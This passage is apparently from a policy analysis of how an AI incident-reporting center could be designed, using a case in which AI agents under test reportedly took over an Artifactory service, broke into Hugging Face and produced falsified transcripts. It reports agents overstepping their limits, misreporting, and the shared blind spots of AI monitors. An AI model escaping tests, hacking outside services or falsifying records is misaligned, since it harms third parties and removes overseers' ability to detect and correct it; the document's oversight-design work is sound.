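Political pressure could suppress warnings or exaggerate them. The current US task force answers to a president who opposes anything that would "stifle" AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported, so its analysts might hesitate to issue a warning that implied a pause. A different government might exaggerate a threat to justify controls it already wanted. Approval requirements could also hold back warnings. Canada's disease-monitoring network had helped detect SARS, but in 2019 managers began requiring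 senior approval for its international alerts, which then stopped for more than a year, *The Globe and Mail* reported in 2020.

Several centers with a shared index may be the best compromise. Each would keep its own detailed files but submit identifying details, such as server addresses and odd file names, to an index they could all search. Any center could issue a warning with its probability estimate, and the others could attach a dissent but couldn't block it. A named analyst would have to follow up each match, because the problem in 2009 was that people had access to the evidence but no one was responsible for following it up.

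### Human or AI analysts

Suppose ten developers each report 50 near misses a week. At half an hour each, reading the reports would take 250 hours a week, which about seven full-time analysts could manage. But a year's 26,000 reports form about 338 million pairs, far too many for people to compare.

Ordinary database software can find exact matches in server names or stolen credentials. Matching descriptions written in different words requires a language model, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend AI tools for sorting alerts. Such a tool risks sharing a fault with the agents it checks, or with the other tools meant to catch its mistakes. Suppose two AI readers each miss 10 percent of dangerous reports. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of those reports will get past both. But if a shared fault makes both always miss the same 8 percent, adding the second reader only reduces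 the share missed from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

A center should therefore use models from different developers, although models trained on similar text may still share some blind spots. People should read a random sample of the reports that the software dismisses, and testers should add artificial cases to measure what it misses.

### Access to developers' logs

A report contains only what its author noticed and chose to include. METR's investigators learned of the falsified transcripts only because OpenAI had given them access and supplied more material on their last visit. Investigators shouldn't need a company's permission for such access, at least after a serious incident.

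Constant access to all logs would be harder to justify. It would expose users' conversations and trade secrets, and make the center an attractive target for spies and perhaps for rogue agents. For most searches, the center would only need the power to send developers and cloud companies a list of details from an incident and require them to check their records and answer by a deadline. Investigators would get full transcripts only if there was a match. Because the center would be relying on companies to search honestly, investigators would need to repeat some searches themselves.

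### Could a better design have linked the alerts in July?

OpenAI discovered the takeover of Artifactory on July 5 and Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16, but the companies didn't connect the two until July 20. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. The FBI therefore had Hugging Face's side of the case but apparently not OpenAI's.

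California's law would not have helped in time, because even if the takeover had met its definition, OpenAI's 15-day reporting period would have run until July 20. The EU code's reporting period for the Hugging Face breach would have started only once OpenAI knew its model was involved. An outside monitor relying on public evidence would have had Hugging Face's announcement but nothing to match it with.

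A center that received reports of near misses within 72 hours would have known about the takeover by July 8. After Hugging Face reported an intrusion by AI agents, an analyst could have searched for recent escapes, found OpenAI's report and called OpenAI on July 16, or earlier if Hugging Face had told the center before telling the public. Calling OpenAI would have been an obvious step if the center had 5 similar reports, but much less obvious if it had 500.

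The power to make developers search their records might have worked even without the earlier report. A list of the stolen logins and the times they were used could have led OpenAI to its own agents within a day or two. OpenAI might then have stopped the runs before agents took over Artifactory again on July 19. A request to look for any traffic to Hugging Face would have been useless, because AI developers use the site constantly.

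Neither design would have prevented the original intrusion, which was over by July 13. Preventing it would have required someone to intervene between the discovery on July 5 and the restart of hacking tests on July 7. The most promising design would have been a quick version of METR's independent investigation, with a rule that tests could not resume until an outside reviewer had examined why the agents took over the service. The reviewer might still have approved the restart, since OpenAI had repaired the flaw, but would have had a reason to ask about the message board that responders had found on June 27.
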